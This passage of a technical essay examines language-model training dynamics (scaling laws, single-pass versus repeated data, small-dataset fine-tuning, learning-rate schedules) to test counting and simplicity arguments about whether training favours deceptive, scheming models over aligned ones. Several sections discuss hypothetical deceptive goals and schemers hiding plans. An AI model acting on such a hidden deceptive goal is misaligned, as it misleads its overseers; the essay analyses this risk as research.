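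Hoffmann and colleagues agreed that developers should stop training early, but thought they were stopping much too early. Given ten times as much computation, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the network 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2. They called the large models of the time undertrained, meaning trained on too few tokens for their size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists about 1.7 tokens per parameter for GPT-3 and about 1 for DeepMind's Gopher, compared with a recommended 20.

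The formula shows why following this advice still leaves a network short of convergence. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget fixes the product of N and D. The loss is then lowest when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

With the corrected constants, α and β are almost equal, so the best use of a compute budget leaves nearly as much loss from limited training as from limited size. Chinchilla is close to this balance, with 0.075 nats from limited training and 0.081 from limited size. Gopher used about the same amount of compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it 0.132 nats from limited training and 0.050 from limited size, which add up to more than Chinchilla's two terms.

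Many developers now train on well over 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller network is cheaper to run after training. Microsoft AI describes its main runs as "over-trained", with 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter. MAI-Base-1 was trained on about 860 tokens per active parameter, or 31 counting all parameters.

A network can be over-trained in this sense and still be undertrained in Kaplan's, because the formula's loss from limited training depends on the total number of tokens, not the number per parameter. With the corrected constants, a network with 1 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, or 1,000 per parameter, has 0.36 nats of excess loss from its small size and 0.085 from limited training. The second figure is slightly higher than Chinchilla's. For 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss from limited training of about 0.025 nats. That is only a rough guide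 to MAI-Base-1, which has a different design and used far more data than any of the runs behind the formula.

Small networks trained on enormous amounts of data provide more direct evidence. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) considers two possible signs of convergence, that the loss on held-out text stops improving or that it starts to get worse, and neither happened in its experiments. Networks with 15 million parameters still improved when trained four times as long, and the paper treats 500 billion tokens, over 30,000 per parameter, as a lower bound on their point of convergence. It concludes that for large text datasets "convergence is not a proper criteria".

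MAI-Base-1 appears to have some excess loss, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better on all four of Microsoft AI's held-out tests. On questions and answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a loss of 0.434 bits per byte against MAI-Base-1's 0.442, so at least 0.008 bits per byte of MAI-Base-1's loss was reducible. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a larger model, so this comparison does not show how much of the difference more training could have removed.

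### Why progress slows down

In the number game, each example eliminated some rules, and the learner never had to give up one example to satisfy another. A network in pretraining does have to make such trade-offs. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained networks with 14 million to 472 million parameters and followed the loss on individual tokens. In every network, the overall loss fell quickly for about 5,000 steps, then abruptly began to fall much more slowly. The loss of OLMo-7B, a larger public model, followed the same pattern and was about 2.64 at the slowdown and 2.03 at the end of training.

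The slowdown could have happened because the losses on individual tokens had stopped changing much. To check this, the researchers measured how far improvements on some tokens cancelled out against losses on others:

D = 1 − |sum of the changes| / sum of the sizes of the changes.

D is 0 if the loss on every token moves in the same direction, and 1 if the changes cancel completely. During the slowdown, D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. At 0.95, if the losses on some tokens fell by 52.5 nats in total, the losses on others rose by 47.5, so the total loss fell by only 5. The increased cancellation made the loss fall about ten times more slowly, while the shrinking size of the changes slowed it by a factor of only 1.5.

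Mircea and colleagues trace this to conflicting gradients, since a step that lowers the loss on one token tends to raise it on another. Larger networks suffer less from the problem, and the researchers hope that better training methods could reduce it, so it does not prove that the loss cannot fall further. But it is consistent with the estimates of capacity, because a network that cannot store every detail of its corpus has to give up accuracy on some tokens to gain it on others.

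### What remains of the set of fitting models

Under the strict definition, then, the version space of a pretraining corpus is empty, because no setting of the parameters gives every token a probability of 1. None comes close on a corpus as large as MAI-Base-1's. Bayes' rule for noiseless labels would divide by zero here, because the total prior of the consistent hypotheses is zero.

A set of models with the lowest possible loss exists in principle. A computer stores each parameter with a limited number of bits, so a network has a finite, though enormous, number of possible settings, and at least one must have the lowest loss. Xu's random choice and Hubinger's search for the simplest model could both apply to this set instead. But developers stop training before reaching the lowest loss, so neither describes the network that pretraining produces.

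Someone who wants to keep the counting argument could apply it to the larger set of models whose loss is at least as low as the trained network's. This set contains the trained network, so it is not empty, but its members do not all have the same loss. If a deceptive model predicts slightly worse than an aligned one, both could be in the set, and comparing only their priors would ignore that difference.

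## What a single pass over the data optimises

In a single pass over the data, each training step lowers the population loss on average. Aitchison sets out the short proof. In the picture of training as elimination, training instead lowers the loss on a fixed set of examples, so what a training example can do to a hypothesis differs between the two.

### Why a fresh batch gives an unbiased gradient

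Let w stand for the network's parameters and q_w(y | x) for the probability it gives to the next token y after the text x. The training loss is an average over the N examples in the training set,

L_train(w) = −(1/N) Σ ln q_w(yᵢ | xᵢ),

and the population loss is an average over everything the source could produce,

L_pop(w) = −E[ln q_w(y | x)],

where E means the average over fresh draws of x and y. Nobody can compute the population loss exactly, because that would take unlimited text.

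At step t, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes their average loss. Suppose that the run has never used these examples before. The current parameters w_t depend on the random starting point and on earlier batches, but not on this one. Even for someone who knows w_t, the batch is still a random draw from the source, so

E[batch loss | w_t] = L_pop(w_t).

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so it is also true that

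E[batch gradient | w_t] = gradient of L_pop at w_t.

The batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the population gradient. The error from any one batch may be large, but the errors average to zero across batches.

Take the weather forecasts again, with a true probability of 0.6 for "sunny" and 0.4 for "wet". A network has one parameter z, which sets its probability of "sunny" to q = 1/(1 + e^−z). The gradient with respect to z is q − 1 if the next word is "sunny" and q if it is "wet". Over fresh documents, the average is

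0.6 × (q − 1) + 0.4 × q = q − 0.6,

which is zero when q is 0.6, the true probability. Every document pushes q towards 0 or 1, but the pushes balance at 0.6.

### What changes on the second pass

Now suppose that the dataset has only five such documents, four of them with "sunny", and that training goes through them repeatedly. The average gradient is q − 0.8, so q settles at 0.8 instead of 0.6. If the network can recognise each document from its earlier text, it can learn a separate q for each one, and the loss is lowest when q is 1 for the four "sunny" documents and 0 for the fifth. Aitchison makes the general point that the network with the lowest training loss is certain of the observed token at every training point.

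The proof fails for repeated examples because the parameters have already moved in response to them. Given w_t, a repeated example is a random draw from the empirical distribution rather than from the source. The empirical distribution gives each of the N training examples probability 1/N and everything else zero.

The two targets may diverge only after many epochs. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) describes small language models trained repeatedly on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Their loss on held-out text reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), the held-out loss of networks with 14 to 59 million parameters showed no clear rise even after 64 epochs. This delay matters because many real runs repeat some of their data.

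In *One Epoch Is All You Need*, Komatsuzaki (2019) made an early case for using each example once. At the time, developers trained for many epochs, such as 100 for the first GPT and 40 for BERT. Komatsuzaki trained a network with 45 million parameters for 65,000 steps, either on 45 million tokens ten times over or on 450 million tokens once. The single-pass run matched the best loss of the ten-pass run in about 20,000 steps, a speedup of 3.3 times. For a network with 18 million parameters, the speedup was 1.9 times.

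Komatsuzaki saw no overfitting in a single pass, and the average loss on recent batches closely approximated the test loss. Dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network during training, only slowed learning. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) confirms this. Models trained without dropout had a lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and, after fine-tuning, question answering. We would expect this from the proof, since a single pass leaves little overfitting for dropout to prevent.

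### Limits of the proof

An unbiased gradient points downhill on average, but that does not determine how far a run will reduce the loss. Aitchison claims only that gradient descent with a small enough learning rate finds a local optimum of the population loss, a point that no small change can improve, and real runs stop before reaching one. A network that starts overfitted may also stay overfitted if it trains only briefly.

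The proof also does not establish which of several good solutions training finds. If two regions of parameter space have the same low loss, the network may end up in either, depending on where it started and the gradients it followed. Aitchison shows that Bayesian inference minimises the same loss, averaged over what the data leave uncertain, and concludes that Bayesian methods should not improve overfitting or calibration in single-pass training. But two methods with the same objective can produce different networks, so the proof does not support the premise that training picks among solutions according to a prior.

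The proof also covers only the raw gradient. Most language-model developers use an optimiser called AdamW, which divides a running average of the gradients by a running measure of their size and also applies weight decay. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Implicit Bias* that weight decay can improve results even in single-pass training, where there is no overfitting to prevent. An inductive bias can therefore matter when every example is new.

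Finally, the source of the data may change during a run. Developers often add more mathematics, code or other selected text towards the end, and training then lowers the population loss on the new mixture.

### Examples as measurements

In the number game, one labelled example permanently eliminated a rule. In a single pass, an example contributes to one small update, with no later check that the network still predicts it well. For *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) ran this check after training. They trained networks with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, then computed each final network's loss on its training batches, in the order it had seen them.

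The final networks did about as well on early training batches as on text they had never seen. They did better on batches from a later stretch of training, whose position depended on the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. When the learning rate fell to zero at the end, this advantage disappeared for the last batches, because those updates hardly changed the parameters. The advantage was smaller for networks trained on more tokens per parameter.

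Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, tracked individual batches while training a 1.5-billion-parameter network on 210 billion tokens. The network's predictions for a batch improved sharply after the update on it, and much of the improvement then faded. They also added benchmark questions with their correct answers to the training data. Four copies of a question raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. If training had eliminated every hypothesis that disagreed with an example, four copies would have been more than enough for the network to learn the answer.

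Networks retain some information about earlier batches. In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), a network's memory of a specially inserted batch declined towards a baseline that depended on the network's size. But retaining part of a batch is a much weaker constraint than having to fit all of it.

Each example is more accurately seen as a noisy measurement of the population loss. Suppose that one network's loss is 0.001 nats per token lower than another's, and that the difference typically varies by 0.5 nats from token to token. If the tokens were independent, an average over n tokens would have a random error of about 0.5/√n, so it would take 250,000 tokens to bring the error down to the size of the difference. One sentence would therefore provide almost no evidence about which network is better, while a batch of four million tokens would usually be enough to tell.

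For deceptive models, the premise that they tie with aligned models on the training data therefore becomes the premise that they tie in expected loss. Suppose the two differ only in situations that make up a fraction ε of the text, where the deceptive model's loss is d nats higher. The difference in expected loss is then ε × d. If such situations never occur in the source, the difference is zero, as with the rule about 32. A single pass therefore doesn't protect against a model that behaves differently only in situations absent from the training text.

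But a tie is harder to achieve here than in the number game, where every surviving rule had a perfect score. Carlsmith suggested that schemers might do slightly worse because they waste effort on plotting. A network that could fit everything would have spare capacity for this, but a network in pretraining does not, so any capacity it used for plotting would probably reduce its accuracy on ordinary text. Nobody has measured that reduction, and it may be tiny, but training would penalise the deceptive model for it on every batch.

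Expected loss doesn't fully determine what training produces either, because training never compares two finished models. It adjusts one network, using a gradient that depends only on how small changes to that network would affect the loss. For example, a deceptive goal might lower the loss only once the network also understands that it is in training and can plan far ahead. Until then, the gradient does nothing to build that goal, however well the finished model would predict. An alternative is to score a hypothesis by its total prediction loss over the whole pass, which would favour hypotheses that predict well early on.

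### The Deep Bootstrap experiments

Much of the evidence about inductive bias comes from small networks that fitted their training data exactly. Whether it applies to single-pass training depends on how similar the two kinds of training are. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, compared them directly. In what they call the Real World, a network trains on the same examples many times. In the Ideal World, an identical network trains for the same number of steps, but every batch is new. They then write

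Real World test error = Ideal World test error + gap.

If the gap is small, a network that generalises well from repeated data does so because it would also learn quickly from fresh data.

CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, had far too few images for the main experiments, so the researchers used a generative model to make six million similar images and an accurate classifier to label them. Real World networks trained on 50,000 of these images for up to 100 epochs, while Ideal World networks trained on five million, using each once. Both stopped early if the Real World network's training error fell to 1%.

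The comparison used soft-error, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. At the end of training, the soft-errors in the two worlds were very close for a range of standard designs. For 500 randomly generated designs, with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, they were often within 3% of each other. A second task, telling hunting dogs from birds in real photographs, compared 120 epochs on 10,000 images with fewer than 8 epochs on 155,000. The results were again similar, although the second run only approximated training on fresh data.

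One experiment compared a convolutional network, a design suited to images, with a fully connected network that could express every function the convolutional one could. Both got nearly all of the 50,000 training images right, but the convolutional network did much better on new images. It also did better, by almost the same amount, in the Ideal World, which has no small training set to fit. The difference can therefore be explained by how fast each network learns from fresh data, without the usual assumption that training has an inductive bias towards better solutions in the convolutional network's version space.

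The gap is sometimes large. It was larger with few training images and without data augmentation (training on randomly shifted and flipped copies of the images). It was also large for a linear regression with 20 examples in 1,000 dimensions, where the true relationship was linear. Nakkiran and colleagues add that it can be large when the test error rises and then falls again during training.

The choice of measure matters too. The two worlds had similar soft-error, but their test losses were very different, because networks trained to convergence on repeated data became far too confident. The forecasts show how this can happen. A network that gives "sunny" 0.6 and "wet" 0.4 has an average soft-error of

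1 − (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.48.

A network that gives "sunny" a probability of 60% and "wet" a probability of 40% in every new document has a soft-error of 0.48. So does a network that is certain of "sunny" in a random 60% of new documents and certain of "wet" in the others. But the first network has a loss of 0.67 nats, while the second has an infinite loss because it is sometimes certain of the wrong word. Pretraining minimises the loss, so the two worlds are least alike on the measure that matters most for language models.

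### Which evidence carries over

The Deep Bootstrap results make it more likely that a broad tendency to generalise, such as the one Mingard and colleagues measured in small networks, also exists in single-pass training. They give much less support for applying the grokking results to single-pass training, because the comparison stops once the training error is small, and nearly all of the generalising in Power and colleagues' experiment happened after that point. Similar average error is also weak evidence about behaviour on rare inputs, where a deceptive model would differ from an aligned one.

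Some inductive biases clearly do not carry over to single-epoch pretraining. Small batches give noisier gradients, and researchers have often found that this noise leads multi-epoch training to solutions that generalise better. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) reports an example on two small image datasets, where the networks nearly interpolated the training data. Small batches gave the highest training loss but the lowest test loss.

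Vyas and colleagues found that the benefit disappeared in a single pass, both on two image tasks and with a small GPT-2 model trained on web text. For a given number of steps, larger batches always did better. When they switched a run from small to large batches partway through, its loss dropped quickly and then followed the same curve as a run that had used large batches throughout, sometimes with a delay. The two networks' outputs also became similar. Vyas and colleagues suggest that in single-pass training, noise mostly moves a network around a path it would have followed without the noise.

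This is some evidence for low path dependence, and unlike Hubinger's examples it does not rely on networks that fit their data exactly. But it concerns only one source of variation, batch noise. The parameters did not become similar in any simple sense, and the comparison of outputs again averaged over ordinary inputs.

### Overfitting within a single step

According to the proof, a very small step should, on average, lower the loss on fresh text as much as on the batch that produced it. Mircea and colleagues, who traced the slowdown in pretraining to conflicts between tokens, also compared how single training steps changed the loss on the batch used for the step and on a held-out batch. For a period before the slowdown, however, single steps raised the loss on the held-out text, which suggests that each step was overfitting its own batch.

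After the slowdown, each step's gains and losses on held-out tokens almost cancelled out in networks of every size. They cancelled less on the batch used for that step, especially in larger networks. Over many steps, larger networks improved more on new text, although single steps suggested that they were better mainly at fitting the current batch. Each run used its text only once, so memory of the test examples cannot explain that improvement.

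This is consistent with the proof, which applies to a batch before the network has trained on it. As soon as the network has trained on the batch, the parameters depend on it, so the loss on that batch is too low, just as it is on a second pass.

A step can also raise the population loss even if its direction is right on average. Take one parameter w with a population loss of w²/2, so that the population gradient is w. Let the batch gradient be w plus random noise with a variance of 1. With a learning rate η, the expected loss after one step is

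½[(1 − η)²w² + η²].

At w = 0.1 the loss is 0.005. A step with η = 0.1 raises the expected loss to about 0.009, because the noise adds more to the loss than the gradient removes. With η = 0.01, the expected loss falls slightly, to 0.00495. So Aitchison's condition that the learning rate be small enough is important.

Noise also explains why a series of overfitted steps can add up to general learning. Suppose that in each step the batch-specific part is ten times as large as the general part, which helps with all text. If the batch-specific parts are independent, their total grows only with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, the general part has added up to 10,000 times its one-step size and the batch-specific part to only 100 times, so the general part is ten times as large as the batch-specific part.

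Mircea and colleagues offer a different, informal explanation: larger networks are better at finding directions that help many examples in a batch at once. This could produce overfitting to the batch in a single step and better generalisation over many steps. They say that they have not reconciled these two timescales, and that single-step measurements are noisy. Whichever explanation is right, the parameters of a network partway through a single pass reflect recent batches as well as the population loss. In the one-parameter example, the effect of recent batches is larger when the learning rate is high.

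## Repeated data and fine-tuning, where exact fit returns

The proof that a training step lowers the population loss on average requires every batch to be new. Some runs meet this condition. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens from a collection of 450.5 billion, or 0.89 epochs, so the network saw no document twice. At the end of training, its loss averaged 2.60 over the last 2,000 training batches and was 2.58 on held-out text, as one would expect if both were equally new to the network.

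Even this run may have contained some repetition, because the researchers combined two collections of web pages without removing near-copies that appeared in both. According to Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the company removes near-copies within each snapshot of the web but prefers to keep near-copies across snapshots, because keeping them improves results on tests of knowledge.

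### How often pretraining text repeats

Many developers also repeat text on purpose. For *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) had over 9 trillion tokens available for a mixture of about 6 trillion, so they didn't need to repeat any. But in their experiments, a mixture with several copies of the best 5% of documents did better than one with a single copy of the best quarter. They therefore repeated the best web text up to seven times and left out the worst (the bottom 40%, in one example they give).

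Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, followed a similar policy for their model, Soofi S. They planned to use high-quality sources two to six times, and one collection of German web pages 8.4 times. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, went further and trained their Loopie models for four passes over an entire 570-billion-token collection.

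| Model | Different tokens | Tokens trained on | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-1B | 450 billion available | 400 billion | None (0.89 epochs) |
| Olmo 3 | 9 trillion available | 5.9 trillion | Best web text up to 7 times |
| Laguna M.1 | 27 trillion available | Over 30 trillion | Mostly high-value text |
| Soofi S, first phase | 16 trillion | 20 trillion | High-quality sources 2 to 6 times |
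| MAI-Base-1, main phase | At most 17 trillion | 30 trillion | Code about twice, mathematics about 5 times |
| Loopie, first stage | 0.57 trillion | 2.28 trillion | Everything 4 times |

These figures imply that repeats made up at least 10% of the training tokens for Laguna M.1, 43% for MAI-Base-1 and 75% for Loopie. "Seen only once" is therefore no longer accurate for many runs, although most of them use a typical web page only once or a few times.

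OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish such counts for their leading models, so nobody outside those companies can say how much repetition their training involved. Donaghy and colleagues point out that people who use closed models cannot know how the companies trained them. Even developers who release their models often give only a total number of tokens, according to Droste and colleagues.

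### Why repetition is growing

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold. If developers follow Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to increase parameters and tokens by the same factor, they would double the tokens each time computation quadruples. After five years they would want 32 times as many tokens but have only 1.16 times as much web text.

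Some developers avoid exact repeats by having a language model rewrite existing documents. Poolside concluded that it had repeated the most valuable text in Laguna M.1's training data too much, and used rewriting more for its next model, Laguna XS.2. About 13% of that model's training mixture was synthetic. Rewritten documents count as new tokens, but they repeat much of the original information in different words.

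### Pretraining when text is scarce

Kim and colleagues trained networks on 200 million tokens. More passes over the text at first helped a network with 300 million parameters and the usual settings, but further passes raised its held-out loss even as its training loss kept falling. Larger networks didn't solve the problem, since ten times as many parameters improved the held-out loss by less than 0.1 nats, and a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

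Much stronger weight decay prevented this. Developers commonly set it to 0.1, but the two largest networks did best at 3.2, with eight passes over the text. Smaller networks did best with 16 passes and a weight decay of 0.8 or 1.6. With these settings, the held-out loss fell steadily as the networks grew.

Averaging the predictions of a group of networks, called an ensemble, helped even more. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters each, which differed only in their random starting points and the order of their data, did better than the estimated limit for a single network of any size. Individual networks trained this way had almost the same loss, with a standard deviation of about 0.008 nats, but they must have made different predictions, or averaging would not have helped. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need about five times as much data to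 match the best results from large ensembles of large networks.

The largest network in these runs probably has enough capacity to fit its training text exactly. Its held-out loss was about 3.5 nats, or 5 bits, per token, so an exact fit would require memorising roughly 5 bits for each of 200 million tokens, or 1 billion bits in total. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the network's 1.4 billion parameters could hold about 5 billion bits.

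But networks need many more than eight passes to use their full capacity, and strong weight decay makes memorising harder. A developer who wanted an exact fit would probably have to keep training long after the network started getting worse at predicting new text. Developers want good predictions, so they have a reason to stop well before that.

Repetition also has little effect if the dataset is large enough. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Loopie model with 6 billion parameters for ten epochs on instructions, reasoning, code and similar material. The losses on training and evaluation text nearly coincided throughout. The training loss also didn't drop suddenly at the start of a new epoch, as it would if the network had memorised the examples.

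Gao and colleagues attribute this largely to their batches of 128 million tokens, about 1,000 times the usual size for fine-tuning. They say conventional fine-tuning often begins to overfit between the second and fourth epochs. The size of the dataset may matter just as much. The ten epochs came to 2 trillion tokens, or 200 billion per epoch. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the network could store only about 0.1 bits for each token in an epoch.

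### Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples

Many fine-tuning datasets are small enough for a network to memorise completely. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is better to train on many examples once or on a few examples many times. They fine-tuned three base models on other language models' responses to problems in mathematics, coding and other areas. Each example included a long chain of reasoning and was up to 10,000 tokens long.

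Each update used one example, so the number of updates equalled the number of examples times the number of epochs. With 51,200 updates, a model could train on 51,200 examples once or on 400 examples 128 times. The researchers chose the learning rate that worked best for a single epoch and used it for every run, which should have favoured the single-epoch runs.

The table shows results for two of the models after 51,200 updates. Token accuracy, measured on a sample of the training data, is the percentage of response tokens to which the model gave the highest probability. The test score is the model's average accuracy on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

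| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B: token accuracy | Olmo3-7B: test score | Qwen3-4B: token accuracy | Qwen3-4B: test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7 | 17.2 | 76.6 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 25,600 | 78.8 | 22.6 | 81.5 | 16.2 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2 | 36.5 | 96.1 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0 | 38.5 | 99.9 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 100.0 | 12.4 |

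Depending on the test, Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher after 128 epochs on 400 examples than after one epoch on 51,200. Its gains levelled off at about the point where it predicted every training token correctly. The smaller Qwen3-4B did best after eight epochs and had lost most of its gains by 128.

With more epochs, Olmo3-7B's training loss approached zero, while its loss on held-out responses rose substantially. The model solved more problems, even though this pattern would normally be a sign of harmful overfitting. The Deep Bootstrap experiments showed a similar mismatch between test loss and error.

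Part of the improvement came from the models learning to finish their answers. After one epoch, they completed only 24% of answers within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished answer has no final result to score. The quality of the reasoning in the examples seems to have mattered less. In a separate experiment, Olmo3-7B scored 29.3% on GPQA after training for 16 epochs on responses with wrong final answers, compared with 23.4% after training on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues note that the wrong answers may have come from harder problems.

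They suggest that this kind of fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities the base model already had, but they regard the benefit of memorising as an open problem.

Large developers usually stop much earlier. Kopiczko and colleagues report that Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned it on over 2 million examples for two epochs, and that DeepSeek-R1's developers used a large dataset for two or three. In Kopiczko and colleagues' own experiments, token accuracy reached only about 80% after two epochs. Batch sizes and other settings differ, so this result is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the main fine-tuning stages of large models do not reach an exact fit. Projects with small, carefully chosen datasets, such as LIMO, which trained for 15 epochs, come closer.

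### Perfect accuracy and zero loss

A token accuracy of 100% is a weaker condition than a loss of zero. If a network gave every correct token a probability of 0.51, its top choice would always be right, but its loss would be 0.67 nats per token. Olmo3-7B's training loss was much closer to zero than that. But even small losses add up over a long response. At 0.001 nats per token, a 5,000-token response has a total loss of 5 nats, so a network that sampled each token from its predicted probabilities would reproduce the whole response only about once in 150 attempts.

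Accuracy still gives a practical definition of a consistent hypothesis. A network can count as consistent if its most probable token matches the actual token at every position in every training response. No network can meet this definition on a pretraining corpus, because identical openings have different continuations. A small fine-tuning dataset in which every prompt is different has no such conflicts, so its version space has members. Olmo3-7B was in that space, or very close to it, after 32 epochs.

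### The pretrained model as a prior

The version space of a small dataset is enormous, because a few hundred examples barely constrain how a network responds to most other prompts. Those responses depend mainly on what the network was like before fine-tuning. After 32 epochs on the same 1,600 examples, all three base models had a token accuracy of 100%, but their average test scores were 38.8% for Olmo3-7B, 36.2% for Qwen3-8B and 22.9% for Qwen3-4B. The base models must account for most of that difference, since all three fitted the same training examples.

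In Bayesian terms, the pretrained model takes the place of the prior. Instead of random parameters, as in Mingard and colleagues' prior, fine-tuning starts from particular parameters, w₀, that already encode a great deal of knowledge. A simple way to represent this is a prior that favours parameters close to w₀:

P(w) ∝ exp(−‖w − w₀‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖w − w₀‖ is the distance between the two sets of parameters and σ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. If the data only eliminate networks, the most probable survivor is the one in the version space that is closest to the pretrained model.

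This is only a rough model of fine-tuning. Networks with similar parameters can behave differently, and Goldstein and colleagues found networks that generalised badly very near ones that generalised well. The experiments of Mingard and colleagues started from random parameters, so they don't show that fine-tuning selects among fitting networks in proportion to such a prior.

The change of prior could still reverse the conclusion of a simplicity argument. In the earlier invented example, the aligned goal took 30 bits, and the deceptive goals, which shared a 20-bit part, had a total probability of 2^−20. Suppose a pretrained network already has a good concept of what its developers want, so making this its goal takes only 10 more bits. The aligned goal would then have a probability of 2^−10, about a thousand times the deceptive goals' total.

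But a network that has read about people with hidden long-term plans may also need less new information to become deceptive. If the shared part took only 5 bits instead of 20, the deceptive goals would be 32 times as probable as the aligned one. Nobody knows the real numbers. The comparison depends on how much information each goal adds to a particular pretrained network, which can't be found by counting all possible goals.

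### The single-epoch objection after fine-tuning

Hubinger guessed that deception would come from later stages of training, not from pretraining alone, so the objection that pretraining has no version space doesn't address the main worry. Fine-tuning on a small dataset does have a version space, and training can reach it.

The line between pretraining and fine-tuning is also less clear than it was. In the second stage of Loopie's pretraining, about 28% of the data came from a collection of fine-tuning-style examples, and Soofi S's pretraining included some instruction data from the start. A base model trained this way is not purely a predictor of ordinary text, so Hubinger's guess may not apply to it.

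But small datasets do not fit Hubinger's argument well either, because it assumes enough revealing examples to force the model to fully understand what the developers want. A few hundred worked solutions are unlikely to do that. Millions of varied examples might, but developers usually train on datasets of that size for only two or three epochs, which probably leaves the model well short of an exact fit.

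On-policy reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset for the model to fit, because each update changes the attempts that the model generates and trains on next.

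## How learning-rate schedules and stopping time shape the result

A version space depends only on the training data and on what the network can express. The network that pretraining produces also depends on the size of the training steps throughout the run and on when the run ends. Developers choose both, so two runs on the same text can produce different networks.

### Warmup, constant phase and decay

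Most runs begin with a warmup, in which the learning rate rises from zero to its peak over a few thousand steps. What comes next depends on the schedule. In the cosine schedule, which Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, call the most popular one for language models, the rate starts to fall as soon as warmup ends:

η_t = η_max × [(1 + α)/2 + (1 − α)/2 × cos(πt/T)].

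Here t is the number of steps since warmup, T is the total number of steps after warmup, and α is the final rate as a fraction of the peak, usually 0.1. With that value, the rate is 55% of its peak halfway through the run and 23% after three quarters.

The warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only at the end, often over the last 10 or 20% of the steps. Developers can therefore train for as long as they like and add a short decay whenever they want a finished network. The cosine schedule depends on the total number of steps, so developers have to fix the length of the run before they start. If they stop a cosine run halfway, the rate is still at 55% of its peak, and the network is worse than one from a complete run of half the length.

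In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) trained networks with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Each run decayed the learning rate at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, and returned it to its peak after the first two decays. At all three points, the loss was within 0.006 nats of the loss from a separate run with a cosine schedule planned for that length.

### Why the loss drops during decay

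During the constant phase of a warmup-stable-decay run, the loss stays above that of a cosine run, but it falls sharply once the learning rate starts to come down and often ends lower than the cosine run's. Wen and colleagues explain this by comparing the loss to a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. At a high learning rate, the network moves quickly along the floor, but noise in the gradients keeps pushing it up the sides. Lowering the rate keeps the network near the floor but slows its movement along it.

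An example with two parameters shows the trade-off. Let x be the position across the valley and y the position along it, with

L = x²/2 − 0.01y.

Suppose the gradient for x has random noise with a variance of 1. A step with learning rate η moves y forward by 0.01η, which lowers the loss by 0.0001η. The noise keeps x bouncing, which adds about η/4 to the average loss. The table shows the average change in loss since the start for two constant learning rates.

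| Steps | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.015 | +0.0015 |
| 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −0.075 | −0.0075 |

For the first 2,500 steps the higher rate looks worse, although the network has moved ten times as far along the floor. If the rate then drops from 0.1 to 0.01 at step 10,000, the bouncing dies down and the loss falls by about 0.022 in 200 steps, compared with 0.002 in the previous 200.

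Wen and colleagues prove a similar result for many parameters. The extra loss from bouncing is proportional to the current learning rate, so the learning rate acts a little like a temperature. The distance travelled along the floor depends on the sum of all the learning rates so far. Batch size also matters, because doubling it halves the variance of the noise. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, a straight floor and no noise along it. It is a conjecture that the loss in pretraining has this shape.

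To check it, the researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters at a constant learning rate and measured the loss along the straight line between its parameters after 20 billion tokens and after 25 billion. The loss dipped in between, as if the two networks lay on opposite sides of a valley. When they decayed the rate over those 5 billion tokens instead, the loss fell smoothly all the way along the line.

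They also suggest that predictable tokens form the valley's floor and unpredictable ones form its sides. They use an artificial language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. They prove that, at the best parameters, the total curvature of the loss for a city is 1 − Σp², where the p are the probabilities of the names. (Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes, so it is high across the valley and low along it.) This total is 0 if everyone in the city has the same name, and 0.48 for a 60–40 split like that of the weather forecasts.

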